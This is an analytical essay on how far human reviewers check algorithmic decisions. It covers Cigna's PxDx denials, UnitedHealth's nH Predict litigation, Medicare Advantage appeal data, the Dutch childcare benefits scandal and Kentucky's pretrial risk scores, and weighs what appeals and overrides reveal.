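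Most governments missed the deadline to implement the Directive. On 1 December, Simet and Bacciarelli counted three states with the necessary laws. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, lists four that met the deadline: Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had completed consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the Directive. Eight states, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft law. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reports that unions fear some governments will use the new laws to weaken existing protections.

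On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can take late governments to the European Court of Justice, which can fine them, but a fine would not get a suspended driver's case reviewed by a person. A driver generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until the country has put it into national law. Neither France, where the 171 drivers worked, nor the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters, met the deadline. Drivers there can still use Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies without a national law, but they may first have to prove that nobody meaningfully reviewed their case.

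## Health insurance in the United States: doctors who sign in seconds and patients who rarely appeal

In many US states, a doctor must review a claim before a health insurer can deny it on medical grounds. These reviewers are licensed physicians, whereas Uber never made clear what qualifications its employees in Kraków had. A patient who disagrees can appeal to the insurer, and often then to an outside doctor. These rules provide for both review before a denial and review on request. But internal documents suggest that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest insurers, signed hundreds of thousands of denials in about a second each. Patients or their doctors appeal about one in nine denials in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover about half of the people in the federal insurance programme for older and disabled Americans.

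### How PxDx denied claims

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a blood test in autumn 2021 because of bone pain. It confirmed the vitamin D deficiency his doctor had suspected. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". One of the company's medical directors, the doctors it employs to review claims, had signed the denial letter. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in 2023 with The Capitol Forum that this doctor had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

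The system behind the letter is PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". A doctor's bill has one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis, and Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses that justify each procedure. The software pays the claim if the diagnosis is on the list for that procedure, and otherwise sends it to a medical director. Former employees told ProPublica that the medical directors denied these claims in batches with an electronic signature, without seeing any patient records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one said.

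Under the older procedure, a nurse screened a claim and a doctor then reviewed it, which could cost a few hundred dollars per denial. Many of the tests cost no more than that, so Cigna had simply paid for them. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. Officials estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. An ordinary review of each claim would have cost more than it saved, so the change made financial sense only if doctors spent almost no time on each one.

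### What an average of 1.2 seconds means

Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 denials over two months of 2022, according to company documents reported by ProPublica. At that speed, all the denials together would take about 100 hours. The doctor who signed van Terheyden's letter denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed. Spending five minutes on each of the 300,000 claims would have taken 25,000 hours, or the work of about 78 full-time doctors for two months.

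The time spent on each claim may have varied around the 1.2-second average. At 50 claims in ten seconds, each takes a fifth of a second. If doctors handled 99% of the claims at that speed, they could have spent about 100 seconds on each of the remaining 3,000 and still averaged 1.2. So although some patients may have had a brief but real review, most cannot have had one.

The speed also doesn't show how many denials were wrong. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built PxDx, told ProPublica that it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny. If the list is medically sound and the codes are correct, spending an hour on a denial instead of a second wouldn't improve it. A doctor's review matters for patients whose circumstances the list doesn't cover, and a doctor who never opens the files can't identify those patients.

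### Cigna's reply and the lawsuits

Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them. In a longer reply, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster. It said that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that nobody goes without care because the review happens after treatment. According to Cigna, the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and most patients owe nothing after a denial because doctors in the insurer's network should not bill them. Cigna also says that the system only matches codes, without artificial intelligence, and that the savings go to clients such as employers.

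If the 300,000 denials were the other 6%, PxDx handled about 5 million claims in those two months and paid 4.7 million of them promptly. Prompt payment benefits doctors, but it does not show how carefully anyone examined the denied claims. *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, published by Becker's, reports Cigna's position that a physician reviews each unmatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time. The former Cigna doctor also described groups of 50, but the two accounts differ on what the physician did with them.

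When someone has typed the wrong diagnosis code, a doctor's office can also correct it and resubmit the denied claim, which is probably quicker than any appeal. Van Terheyden, however, needed a person to reconsider the medical question. On his first appeal, a different Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the blood test, and Cigna paid. The doctor who heard the first appeal had evidently looked at the records, so giving the original reviewer more time might not have prevented the denial.

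Patients have sued Cigna in California and Connecticut. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* quotes their allegation that Cigna falsely promised that medical directors would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna says the suits misunderstand PxDx. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) in the California case shows that both sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and the court had set the trial for November 2027. The court has not yet ruled on whether the doctors really reviewed the claims.

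Cigna also set time targets for its doctors outside PxDx. A ProPublica article from April 2024, reposted by the campaign group PNHP, describes company dashboards from early 2022 that listed a "handle time" of four minutes for a prior authorisation, the approval that insurers often require before expensive treatment. Decisions about hospital discharge were supposed to take four and a half minutes. Day, who worked there, recalled colleagues protesting that they could not do the cases properly in that time. Four minutes may be enough to review a request for a routine scan, but a patient with a long hospital record could need more, and a doctor measured against the target has a reason not to look for complications.

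### What nH Predict forecasts

Some patients who leave hospital after a fall or a stroke cannot yet manage at home. Medicare can pay for a stay in a skilled nursing facility if the patient needs skilled care every day. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group acquired in 2020, manages these stays for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans using software called nH Predict.

The software estimates how long a patient will stay, how much function they will regain, how much therapy and help at home they will need, and how likely they are to return to hospital. UnitedHealth Group describes these estimates in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a filing in a lawsuit by patients and their families. The plaintiffs' complaint says the software compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with 6 million patient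 records, according to ThinkAdvisor's *UnitedHealth Faces Suit Over AI-Based Medicare Advantage Claim Denials* (2023).

The forecast can be wrong about an individual patient. The dispute is over what staff did when a patient recovered more slowly than predicted.

The families' *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company set targets to keep stays within 1% of the projected days, and disciplined and fired employees who deviated from the projections. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* attributes the report of the 1% target to an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, which cited internal documents. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies the allegation outright.

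If such a target existed, its effect would depend on whether managers applied it to each patient or to the average stay. One per cent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours, so a target for each patient would leave no room for judgement. A target for the average would let a nurse keep one patient longer if another went home early.

UnitedHealth describes the process quite differently. It says its care coordinators, about 2,000 nurses, physical therapists and other staff, can approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 medical directors, who apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient and do not rely on nH Predict. The company says the software helps families and staff prepare for discharge, for example by arranging home care in time.

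According to the same filing, coordinators also use nH Predict when they schedule the next review of a patient's stay, although they make the final choice of date. The forecast could therefore influence when a doctor decides whether to end coverage, even if the doctor never sees it. Suppose two patients recover equally slowly, but the software predicts 14 days for one and 28 for the other. If the coordinator schedules each review near the predicted date, a doctor may end the first patient's coverage two weeks before anyone considers ending the second's.

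### The UnitedHealth lawsuit in 2026

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, writes that UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and that the family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, attributes the cut-off to the algorithm. UnitedHealth admits that Lokken's records show the fractures, that it did not cover his care after the denial, and that someone appealed for him, but it denies using nH Predict to deny care to anyone.

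In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because the Medicare Act overrides them, but allowed the claims for breach of contract to proceed. UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions, and the remaining question is whether it kept that promise. The families could win without a ruling that Lokken needed more time in the facility.

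The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to give the families much of the evidence they would need: how nH Predict works, whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions, and how the company evaluated and disciplined the staff who made recommendations. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the source code or underlying data. The court postponed deciding whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

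That order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing supports the families' suspicion, but the increase alone doesn't show how much of it the software caused. UnitedHealth brought in a new contractor, with its own staff and procedures, at the same time as the software, and the pandemic followed within a year.

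No court has certified the case as a class action. Magistrate Judge Elkins gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask for certification and expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (Elkins, 2026, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*). Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar lawsuit.

Potter explains that the 90% error rate news reports often give for nH Predict is the share of challenged denials that ended in a reversal. The law firm AGG quotes the complaint, which claims that error rate and adds that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The error rate is therefore based only on the few patients who appeal and leaves out the other 9,980.

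### How often patients appeal, and how often they win

*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, uses national data that insurers must report to the government. In 2024 these insurers decided 52.8 million requests for prior authorisation and denied 4.1 million (7.7%) in whole or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded fully or partly.

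That comes to roughly 470,000 appeals, while the other 3.6 million denials went unappealed. About 380,000 appeals succeeded, which changed about 9% of all denials. The data cover every kind of treatment and do not record whether software was involved, so they show how weak the appeal route is, but not how accurate any algorithm is.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives newer figures, which leave out the number of appeals. The largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests in 2025 and overturned 67% of the denials that patients appealed. These averages cover six insurers, exclude urgent requests and give more weight to companies with more members, so comparing them with earlier figures doesn't show a sudden rise in denials or a drop in successful appeals.

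24/7 Wall St.'s *Medicare Advantage Denied Millions of Prior Authorizations Last Year* (2026) reports a federal inspector general's study of how 19 insurers handled requests for skilled nursing facilities. The insurers denied 12% of these requests in June 2024, but individual rates ranged from 0.4% to 23%. A gap that wide makes it doubtful that they all apply the same Medicare criteria, as they are supposed to, though some insurers may receive weaker requests or worse paperwork than others.

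### What successful appeals reveal about the other denials

If patients appeal roughly one in nine denials and win roughly four in five appeals, then out of 900 denials they appeal 100, win 80 and leave 800 unchallenged. The table shows how many of the 900 would be overturned if patients appealed them all, depending on how many of the 800 additional appeals succeeded.

| Success rate if the other 800 had appealed | Denials overturned out of 900 | Share of all denials |
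|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 9% |
| 25% | 280 | 31% |
| 50% | 480 | 53% |
| 80% | 720 | 80% |
| 100% | 880 | 98% |

The appeal data alone are compatible with every row. The 80% that critics of insurers sometimes assume is right only if the patients who didn't appeal had cases as good as those who did. Their cases may have been weaker, since a doctor's office with limited staff will probably appeal where the medical evidence is strongest, and a patient who can see that the plan excludes a treatment may not bother. But their cases could also have been stronger, if the sickest patients, who have the best claim to care, are the least able to appeal.

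There is some evidence that people do not appeal only the strongest cases. If they did, more appeals should have brought in weaker cases and lowered the success rate. The share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, yet more than eight in ten appeals succeeded throughout. Strong selection should also produce higher success rates at insurers where patients appeal less, but Kaiser, where patients appealed just 1.6% of denials, had the lowest success rate, at 51%. At CVS, patients appealed 19.9% of denials, the highest share, and California Insider reports that CVS reversed more than 90% of those denials.

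This makes the top row of the table hard to believe, since some of the unchallenged denials must resemble the ones that additional patients began to appeal, but it doesn't show which row is right. Over those years, insurers changed which treatments needed approval, and Kaiser is unusual because it generally runs its own hospitals.

A successful appeal does not always mean that the first reviewer made a mistake. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied on appeal. The reviewer would have been right based on the original file, although a phone call might have produced the missing document. Some appeals succeed only in part, for example when the insurer approves a few more therapy sessions.

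The rules on appeals may also affect the success rate. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. There is no automatic outside review in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, or in the insurance marketplaces set up under the Affordable Care Act. In 2025, only 47% of appeals succeeded in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the marketplaces. The inspector general has suggested that insurers may review cases more carefully when they know an outsider will check their decisions. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the patients and treatments also differ between these markets. It would be inexpensive to test.

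Independent doctors could avoid the bias from who chooses to appeal by re-examining a random sample of denials that nobody had appealed. With a sample of 400, they could estimate the share they would overturn to within about five percentage points. Michigan's unemployment agency reversed about 70% of its unappealed fraud findings when it re-examined them, but that doesn't show how many medical denials are wrong.

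### Why patients do not appeal

A patient in a nursing facility may be in pain, confused or recovering from surgery, and usually gets only about two days' notice that coverage will end. According to UnitedHealth's filing, the facility gives the patient this notice first, and a detailed explanation follows "only if a member appeals". The patient therefore has to decide whether to appeal before seeing the full reasons for the denial.

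Delay can also make an appeal too risky. In a hypothetical case, a facility charges $400 a day and a patient stays for two weeks while an appeal is under way. If the appeal fails, the family owes $5,600. With a four-in-five chance of success, the expected cost is $1,120, but a family without savings cannot afford to risk the full bill. It may take the patient home, who then misses weeks of therapy even if the appeal later succeeds.

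The effort of appealing puts people off when the bill is small. Van Terheyden, a physician who knew how to argue about a blood test, needed seven months and two appeals to recover $350. ProPublica found that Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who now helps doctors in disputes with insurers, said that "patients will grumble but still write a check". When an in-network doctor is not allowed to bill the patient, the doctor's office has to decide whether a small payment is worth an hour of staff time.

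An insurer gains financially from each of these obstacles, even if it intends none of them. If few denials are reversed because few patients appeal, the insurer also has less reason to make the first review more careful.

### Rules that require a clinician

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting software deny care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent health professional must decide, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. Humanoid Liability, an anonymous website about such cases, counts 19 states considering laws that follow California's example.

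Federal rules also require a physician or another professional with suitable expertise to review any Medicare Advantage denial made on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. Another rule, which KFF says has applied to coverage since 2024, bars these plans from using stricter criteria than traditional Medicare. They may require prior authorisation only to confirm a diagnosis or check that the treatment is medically necessary.

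Rules of this kind are better at ensuring that a doctor signs a denial than at ensuring that the doctor reviews it carefully. Insurers already had to conduct medical reviews when Cigna developed PxDx. California regulations called for a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims, and Maryland expected an insurer's doctors to be objective and flexible. Some Cigna executives wondered whether such quick denials were legal, and a former official said the company's lawyers approved the idea. Every PxDx denial has a doctor's signature, so a regulator that checks only for signatures would not detect a hurried review. SB 1120 is more specific about what the reviewer must consider, which should help a regulator that asks which records the doctor opened and for how long.

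There is little evidence that the newer rules changed reviewers' behaviour. The Medicare Advantage denial rate rose from 6.4% in 2023 to 7.7% in 2024, the first year under the new coverage criteria, and appeals succeeded about as often as before. Careful reviews could still have become more common without changing these rates.

UnitedHealth says its coordinators have not used nH Predict for any part of their prior authorisation reviews since May 2023, a month after the government published the coverage rule. The company may have been preparing for the rule, or reacting to STAT's first article on the software, which appeared that March. It still uses nH Predict for patients who are already in a facility.

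Since January 2026, insurers have had seven days instead of 14 to answer a standard request, and they must give specific reasons for a denial, which should make appeals easier to write. The shorter deadline probably won't rush many doctors, because the median answer in 2025 already took about a day. The federal agency that runs Medicare is also testing a way to collect data by plan and type of treatment, and expects to require this data from all Medicare Advantage plans in 2027. Researchers could then compare denials of nursing care with denials of scans, but they would still need insurers' records to find out how long a doctor spent on each.

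## Childcare benefits in the Netherlands: officials who made the harm worse

Unlike Cigna's doctors, who appear to have denied many claims without opening them, officials at the Dutch tax authority opened the files that software sent them. They asked parents for contracts and receipts, sometimes took months over a case, and left many families far worse off than if nobody had looked. The authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, a scandal that brought down the Dutch government in January 2021.

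Childcare benefit pays part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International's study of the scandal, reports that the benefit covers up to 96% of the cost for families on low incomes and 33.3% for those on high incomes. The tax authority's benefits division pays in advance and calculates the final amount later, so some repayments are normal. About 583,000 households received the benefit in 2020, according to *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, an investigation by the data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens).

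### How the model picked claims

From April 2013 to November 2019, the benefits division used a risk classification model to choose which new claims and changes an official should check. According to *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of an inquiry by the Dutch lower house (Tweede Kamer), the division hired the consultancy Deloitte to develop the model and then rushed it into use over one long weekend. Days earlier, a television programme had exposed a gang that claimed Dutch benefits in the names of people it brought from Bulgaria. Nobody wrote a functional design for the model or assessed its risks to privacy.

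The model's original purpose was to find mistakes, not fraud. It learned from thousands of claims that staff had already marked as correct or incorrect. In a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021), the finance ministry explained that the model gave every draft decision a score from 0 to 1 once a month, before the division made its payments. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of claims scored below 0.2.

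The inputs included household income, benefit debts, the number of children, whether the parent had a partner, the type of childcare and its distance from home. Indicators that better separated correct from incorrect past claims carried more weight. For example, a small parental contribution often raised the score because staff had found more errors in such claims. The 2024 inquiry also lists the age of a parent's citizen service number as an input. A number issued years after someone's birth suggests that the person immigrated.

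Another indicator recorded whether the parent had Dutch nationality. People with dual nationality counted as Dutch. A "no" raised the score, though not enough alone to put a claim near the top. According to the ministry, the indicator lost weight as the model received more examples of correct claims from non-Dutch parents, and the division removed it from the childcare model in October 2018. Some of those examples came from the officials' checks, so human review did help to correct the model. But the correction took five years, and the parents who supplied those examples had to be checked first.

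### What the officials could see

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the 100 claims with the highest scores went to officials for manual checking. The number could vary with staffing. Officials could not see which indicators had raised a score, and the ministry says they did not know the score either. The officials checked each claim against the legal requirements.

Hiding the score and the factors behind it could prevent some harm, since an official who saw 0.95 might keep searching until something turned up, and one who saw that the parent was not Dutch might act on prejudice. But these officials knew that a system had picked the file, so they had a reason to be suspicious without knowing what had raised the score. If they had known that the distance to the daycare centre had raised it, they could have asked about the distance, and a parent could have replied that the centre was next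 to her office.

Parents had to prove their entitlement without knowing what was in doubt. Amnesty reports that when they asked which information was wrong or which document was missing, the authority often did not answer. Unlike many people sent fraud notices in Michigan, the Dutch parents received their letters, but they could not find out what they had to rebut.

The officials' involvement probably also kept these decisions outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The data protection authority set out in 2019 to examine a possible breach of that article, but the three breaches it found all concerned nationality. Amnesty wants the government to explain such decisions to people "regardless of the level of human involvement".

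### From a flag to a full repayment

Suppose a parent with childcare costs of €20,000 a year asks for more hours, and the model puts the claim in the top hundred. The division holds back the increase but keeps paying the old amount. On a new claim, it would hold back the first payment, sometimes for months. An official finds something doubtful and asks for documents. If the parent does not send them, or the division fails to record them properly, the official may cut the benefit even if the claim was correct. The ministry admits that this happened. In this example, the documents arrive and show that the parent left €500 of her own contribution unpaid.

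According to the Tweede Kamer's *Ongekend onrecht* (2020), the report of an earlier parliamentary inquiry, the division would then set the benefit to zero and reclaim all of it. The table compares this "all-or-nothing" approach with a proportional rule, under which the state pays its percentage of the costs parents actually paid.

| Share of costs covered | Benefit received | Repayment, proportional rule | Repayment, all-or-nothing |
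|---|---|---|---|
| 96% (low income) | €19,200 | €480 | €19,200 |
| 33.3% (high income) | €6,660 | €167 | €6,660 |

For the same mistake, the poorer family has to repay almost three times as much as the richer one, and 40 times what it would owe under the proportional rule.

The size of the debt also affected whether the authority considered the family dishonest. An official could label a parent a fraudster however small the error. If that parent then had to repay more than €3,000, Amnesty reports, the authority assumed intent or gross negligence without checking. It used this threshold to process thousands of payment plan requests faster. A €480 error could therefore lead to a €19,200 debt, which the authority could then treat as evidence of bad intent.

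Parents with that second label could not get a payment plan suited to their income. They had to repay in 24 equal monthly instalments, here €800 each, which is nearly half the income of a family living on €20,000 a year. If they failed to pay, the authority could seize their car or force the sale of their home.

A full repayment demand in such a case was correct by the officials' own standard. A more diligent official would have found more unpaid contributions and missing signatures, and therefore put more families in debt. The earlier formula for the errors that reviewers correct and add does not account for this, because it assumes that the rule they apply gives the right answer.

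### An institution that presumed fraud

Many parents got into trouble without the model being involved. In 2013 the tax authority set up a team to find people who organised large-scale benefit fraud, and the team often investigated childcare providers. When it suspected a provider, the benefits division stopped payments as a group to the parents who used that provider, sometimes mid-year and before anyone examined their individual cases. Under this "80/20" approach, officials accepted the risk of stopping payments to honest parents.

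Dulce Gonçalves Tavares received a demand for €125,000, the chair of the 2024 inquiry said when he presented its report (van Nispen, 2024). She had testified that all her payments stopped at once, without a call or an explanation. When she phoned, staff told her she had to pay. She later read in her file how they had discussed her and the other parents from the same daycare centre, and she summed up their attitude as "no mercy".

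In 2019, a government advisory committee concluded that the authority's handling of one group of parents had been institutionally biased. The presumption of fraud was built into the benefits division's working methods, so a second official would have started with the same presumption. If only one official is prejudiced, a colleague may still decide the same case fairly, and experiments can measure the difference between their decisions.

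A financial incentive reinforced the presumption. The division received €25 million a year for extra checks and had to recover that amount by reducing undue benefit payments. Its directors worked towards that target until 2019. In the example above, a full reclaim contributed 40 times as much to the target as a proportional one would have. The authority also used nationality in investigations outside the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, it investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

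The Tweede Kamer's 2024 inquiry found an internal memo from August 2009 that mentions unrest over cases where employees sensed that something was wrong but could not depart from their instructions. The memo was about fraud, so they may have suspected the parents rather than the agency.

### Objections and appeals

A parent who disagreed with a decision could file an objection with the benefits division and then go to an administrative court. In its supervision plan for 2011, the division expected to question people less often before acting, and more of them to object afterwards as a result. In 2017 the National Ombudsman investigated the cases of 232 families, the same group that the advisory committee later examined, and found that the division had stopped their benefits unlawfully and handled their objections far too slowly. By November 2019 the backlog of objections and complaints was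 growing so much that, to free up staff, the division stopped using the model. Managers abandoned it for good in July 2020 because it did not meet GDPR requirements.

The courts offered little help either, because the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. The 2020 inquiry concluded that the law had not required such a harsh practice and that the administrative courts had helped keep it in place for years.

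The division had sought court confirmation of its hard line so that there would be case law to support it. Officials and ministers later cited the judges' acceptance of the practice as one of their reasons for not fixing the problem sooner. A failed appeal can therefore leave one parent with a debt and also persuade the agency that it is treating everyone else correctly.

### How much of the harm came from the model

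The investigations weigh the causes differently, partly because they had different tasks. Amnesty focuses on the model and calls its use racial profiling, but does not attribute all the harm to the model. The Tweede Kamer's 2020 inquiry blames the legislature, the tax authority and the courts. Its assignment excluded risk profiles and the role of lower officials. The 2024 inquiry also covered the model, but could not reconstruct how it had worked because the ministry did not supply the results of the model's monthly runs.

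A rough calculation suggests that the model did not select most of the affected parents. If officials checked 100 childcare claims a month for 79 months, they checked 7,900, and the model selected some people more than once. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. The number of checks may have been higher, since the division also told the Ombudsman that officials in principle checked every claim scoring above 0.8. In 2016 Deloitte observed that staff were increasingly using the scores in other investigations.

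The model made a harsh rule worse for the parents it did select. Parents without Dutch nationality, single parents, families with incomes under €20,000 and those using many hours of childcare were overrepresented among the thousand highest scores. These families tended to receive the largest benefits, so they had the most to lose. The ministry attributes part of this overrepresentation to demographics but cannot rule out bias in the model.

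The all-or-nothing approach seems to explain more of the damage than the model does, because it would still have ruined parents in the group investigations if the model had not existed. Under a proportional rule, the model would still have discriminated and caused delays and intrusive checks, but few ruinous debts. The model helps to explain why the damage fell so heavily on poor and non-Dutch families.

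### The fine and the compensation

The data protection authority ruled in 2020 that the benefits division had unlawfully kept records of Dutch parents' second nationalities, used nationality in the model, and used nationality to look for organised fraud. The regulator judged the last two practices discriminatory. In 2017 the tax authority had told the regulator that nationality was not a criterion for selecting people for extra checks. The director of the benefits division corrected that statement in April 2019.

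Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, reports that the regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million. That is about a ninth of what the division had to earn back each year from its extra checks.

The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused of fraud, and more to those with greater losses. Of the 42,000 who had come forward by June 2021, 19,000 had received a payment. Both are totals from the scheme's first months, so they are minimum figures for 2026, not a final count of victims. Amnesty criticised the fixed sum for offering no effective redress for discrimination, and expected some families to wait years. Parents had to apply themselves, so those who had lost all trust in the tax authority may have been slow to do so.

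The 2024 inquiry warned that a similar scandal could happen again "tomorrow" because the patterns behind it remained. Amnesty International (2026) again listed Dutch social fraud detection among the examples in a report on risk profiling by governments.

### What kind of reviewer would have helped

An official with more information could have asked parents better questions. The ministry designed a replacement for the model on this principle and tested it on 500 rent benefit claims in 2021. Officials knew why the system had selected a claim and told the claimant. Such an explanation would have spared many parents the search for a missing document that no one had named. But even with this information, an official who found the unpaid €500 would still have had to reclaim €19,200.

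Several reviewers from outside the agency, who did not share its savings target, also examined its work, with mixed results. In 2013 a deputy ombudsman questioned the nationality indicator and, after hearing the division's explanation, concluded that the selection rules were not designed to discriminate but could have that effect. The indicator stayed in use for another five years. The data protection authority at first received a wrong answer. The Ombudsman's 2017 investigation was much more thorough, but an ombudsman cannot cancel a debt, and the responsible minister considered the case isolated. Judges were independent and could cancel debts, but for years they upheld the strict approach.

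Allowing officials to depart from the rule would have been the most direct way to reduce the debts. In 2004 the Council of State, which also advises on legislation, recommended a hardship clause that would have let the benefits division make exceptions in distressing cases. The cabinet refused, arguing in effect that the division had to work like a machine and that exceptions would disrupt it. With such a clause, an official could have reduced the €19,200 demand to €480.

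However, an official who presumed fraud and had a savings target might seldom have used the hardship clause to make exceptions. Exceptions can also be unfair, because parents who write persuasive letters may get them more often than parents who struggle with Dutch, and a prejudiced official can withhold them. A proportional rule would have avoided both problems in ordinary cases, leaving the hardship clause for unusual ones.

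Of the three, I would choose power first, but the reviewer who most needed to use it was a judge. On 23 October 2019 the Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing approach. No official checking one file at a time had the authority to make that change.

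## Judges and child protection workers: when overriding the score hurts and when it helps

Dutch benefits officials had to apply the all-or-nothing rule even when it ruined a family. Judges in the United States can usually ignore a risk score, which estimates from someone's record how likely they are to reoffend or miss a court date. Hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, can also override their own score, within limits. In several American courts, judges who overrode the score widened racial gaps or did worse than the score. In Allegheny County, the staff seem to have made up for some of the score's faults.

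These studies cover prior review, not review on request, so they can't show whether people who request a second look get a better decision. They do give some idea of what happens when a reviewer has real power to disagree, which few reviewers in the earlier cases had.

### A lenient default in Kentucky

Kentucky has used algorithms to assess defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. Until July 2013 the algorithm was a checklist. Within 24 hours of an arrest, a court employee called a pretrial officer interviewed the defendant, looked up their record and added up points: seven for a new charge while another case was pending, two for having no verified local address, one for an earlier felony conviction. The officer then presented the case by phone to a judge, who set bail within a few minutes. The officer could tell the judge the risk level (low, moderate or high)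 but not the number of points.

In June 2011 a new law, House Bill 463, required judges to consider the risk level. It also made release without posting money the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges who disagreed had to give a reason, but a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough (Albright, 2025, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*).

Following the default would have required a big change, because about 90% of cases were at low or moderate risk, but judges had granted bail without money in only 32% of cases before the law. The American Constitution Society (2018) reported that if judges had always followed the recommendations, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points. It rose by four, from 63% to 67%. Albright found a larger effect on bail itself, with the share of these defendants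 granted bail without money rising by 15 points. The effects probably differ partly because some of these defendants would otherwise have paid bail and gone home.

Judges overrode the default at different rates for Black and white defendants. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) compared the racial gap before and after the law in 383,080 initial bail decisions, which 563 judges made about male defendants between July 2009 and June 2013. After the law, judges were more likely to demand money from Black defendants than from white defendants at the same risk level. Differences in charges and criminal history explained little of the change.

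In estimates for 2011 to 2013, the default raised the share of defendants who got bail without money by 17.5 percentage points among white defendants and 9.4 points among Black defendants. Both groups started at about 30%. Black defendants were better off than before the law, but the reform opened a gap between them and white defendants with the same scores, even though it applied the same rule to everyone.

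### How a gap can arise without a biased judge

Albright found that much of the gap arose because judges in whiter counties followed the new default more often than judges in counties with more Black residents, not because individual judges treated Black defendants more harshly. In a hypothetical example of how this works, two counties each have 100 defendants who qualify for the default, and each judge treats Black and white defendants exactly alike.

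| | White defendants released without money | Black defendants released without money |
|---|---|---|
| County A, judge follows the default in 80% of cases | 72 of 90 | 8 of 10 |
| County B, judge follows it in 40% of cases | 20 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Both counties | 92 of 140 (66%) | 28 of 60 (47%) |

Persuading the judge in County B to use the default more often would reduce this 19-point gap, but training both judges to recognise their own prejudice would not.

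Differences between judges explained most of the widening of the racial gap for low-risk defendants. For moderate-risk defendants, a gap that had not existed before the law remained even between people who came before the same judge in the same period. Megan Stevenson, who also studied the Kentucky reform, told The Intercept (2020) that judges took the moderate label to mean low risk for a white defendant and higher risk for a Black one. If stereotypes caused that, it is a case of selective adherence. "Moderate" is also vague, and judges who heard "nine points out of 24" instead might have relied less on assumptions.

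The main weakness of the Kentucky evidence is that nobody recorded what officers told judges on the phone, so judges may have had good reasons for some overrides that don't appear in the data. The 2019 analysis also compares bail decisions, not what defendants did afterwards, so it can't show how many overrides prevented a crime or a missed court date. No journal has published it, and at the end of 2025 Albright listed it among "resting papers". The April 2025 successor is about why judges follow recommendations at all, and its main results do not cover race.

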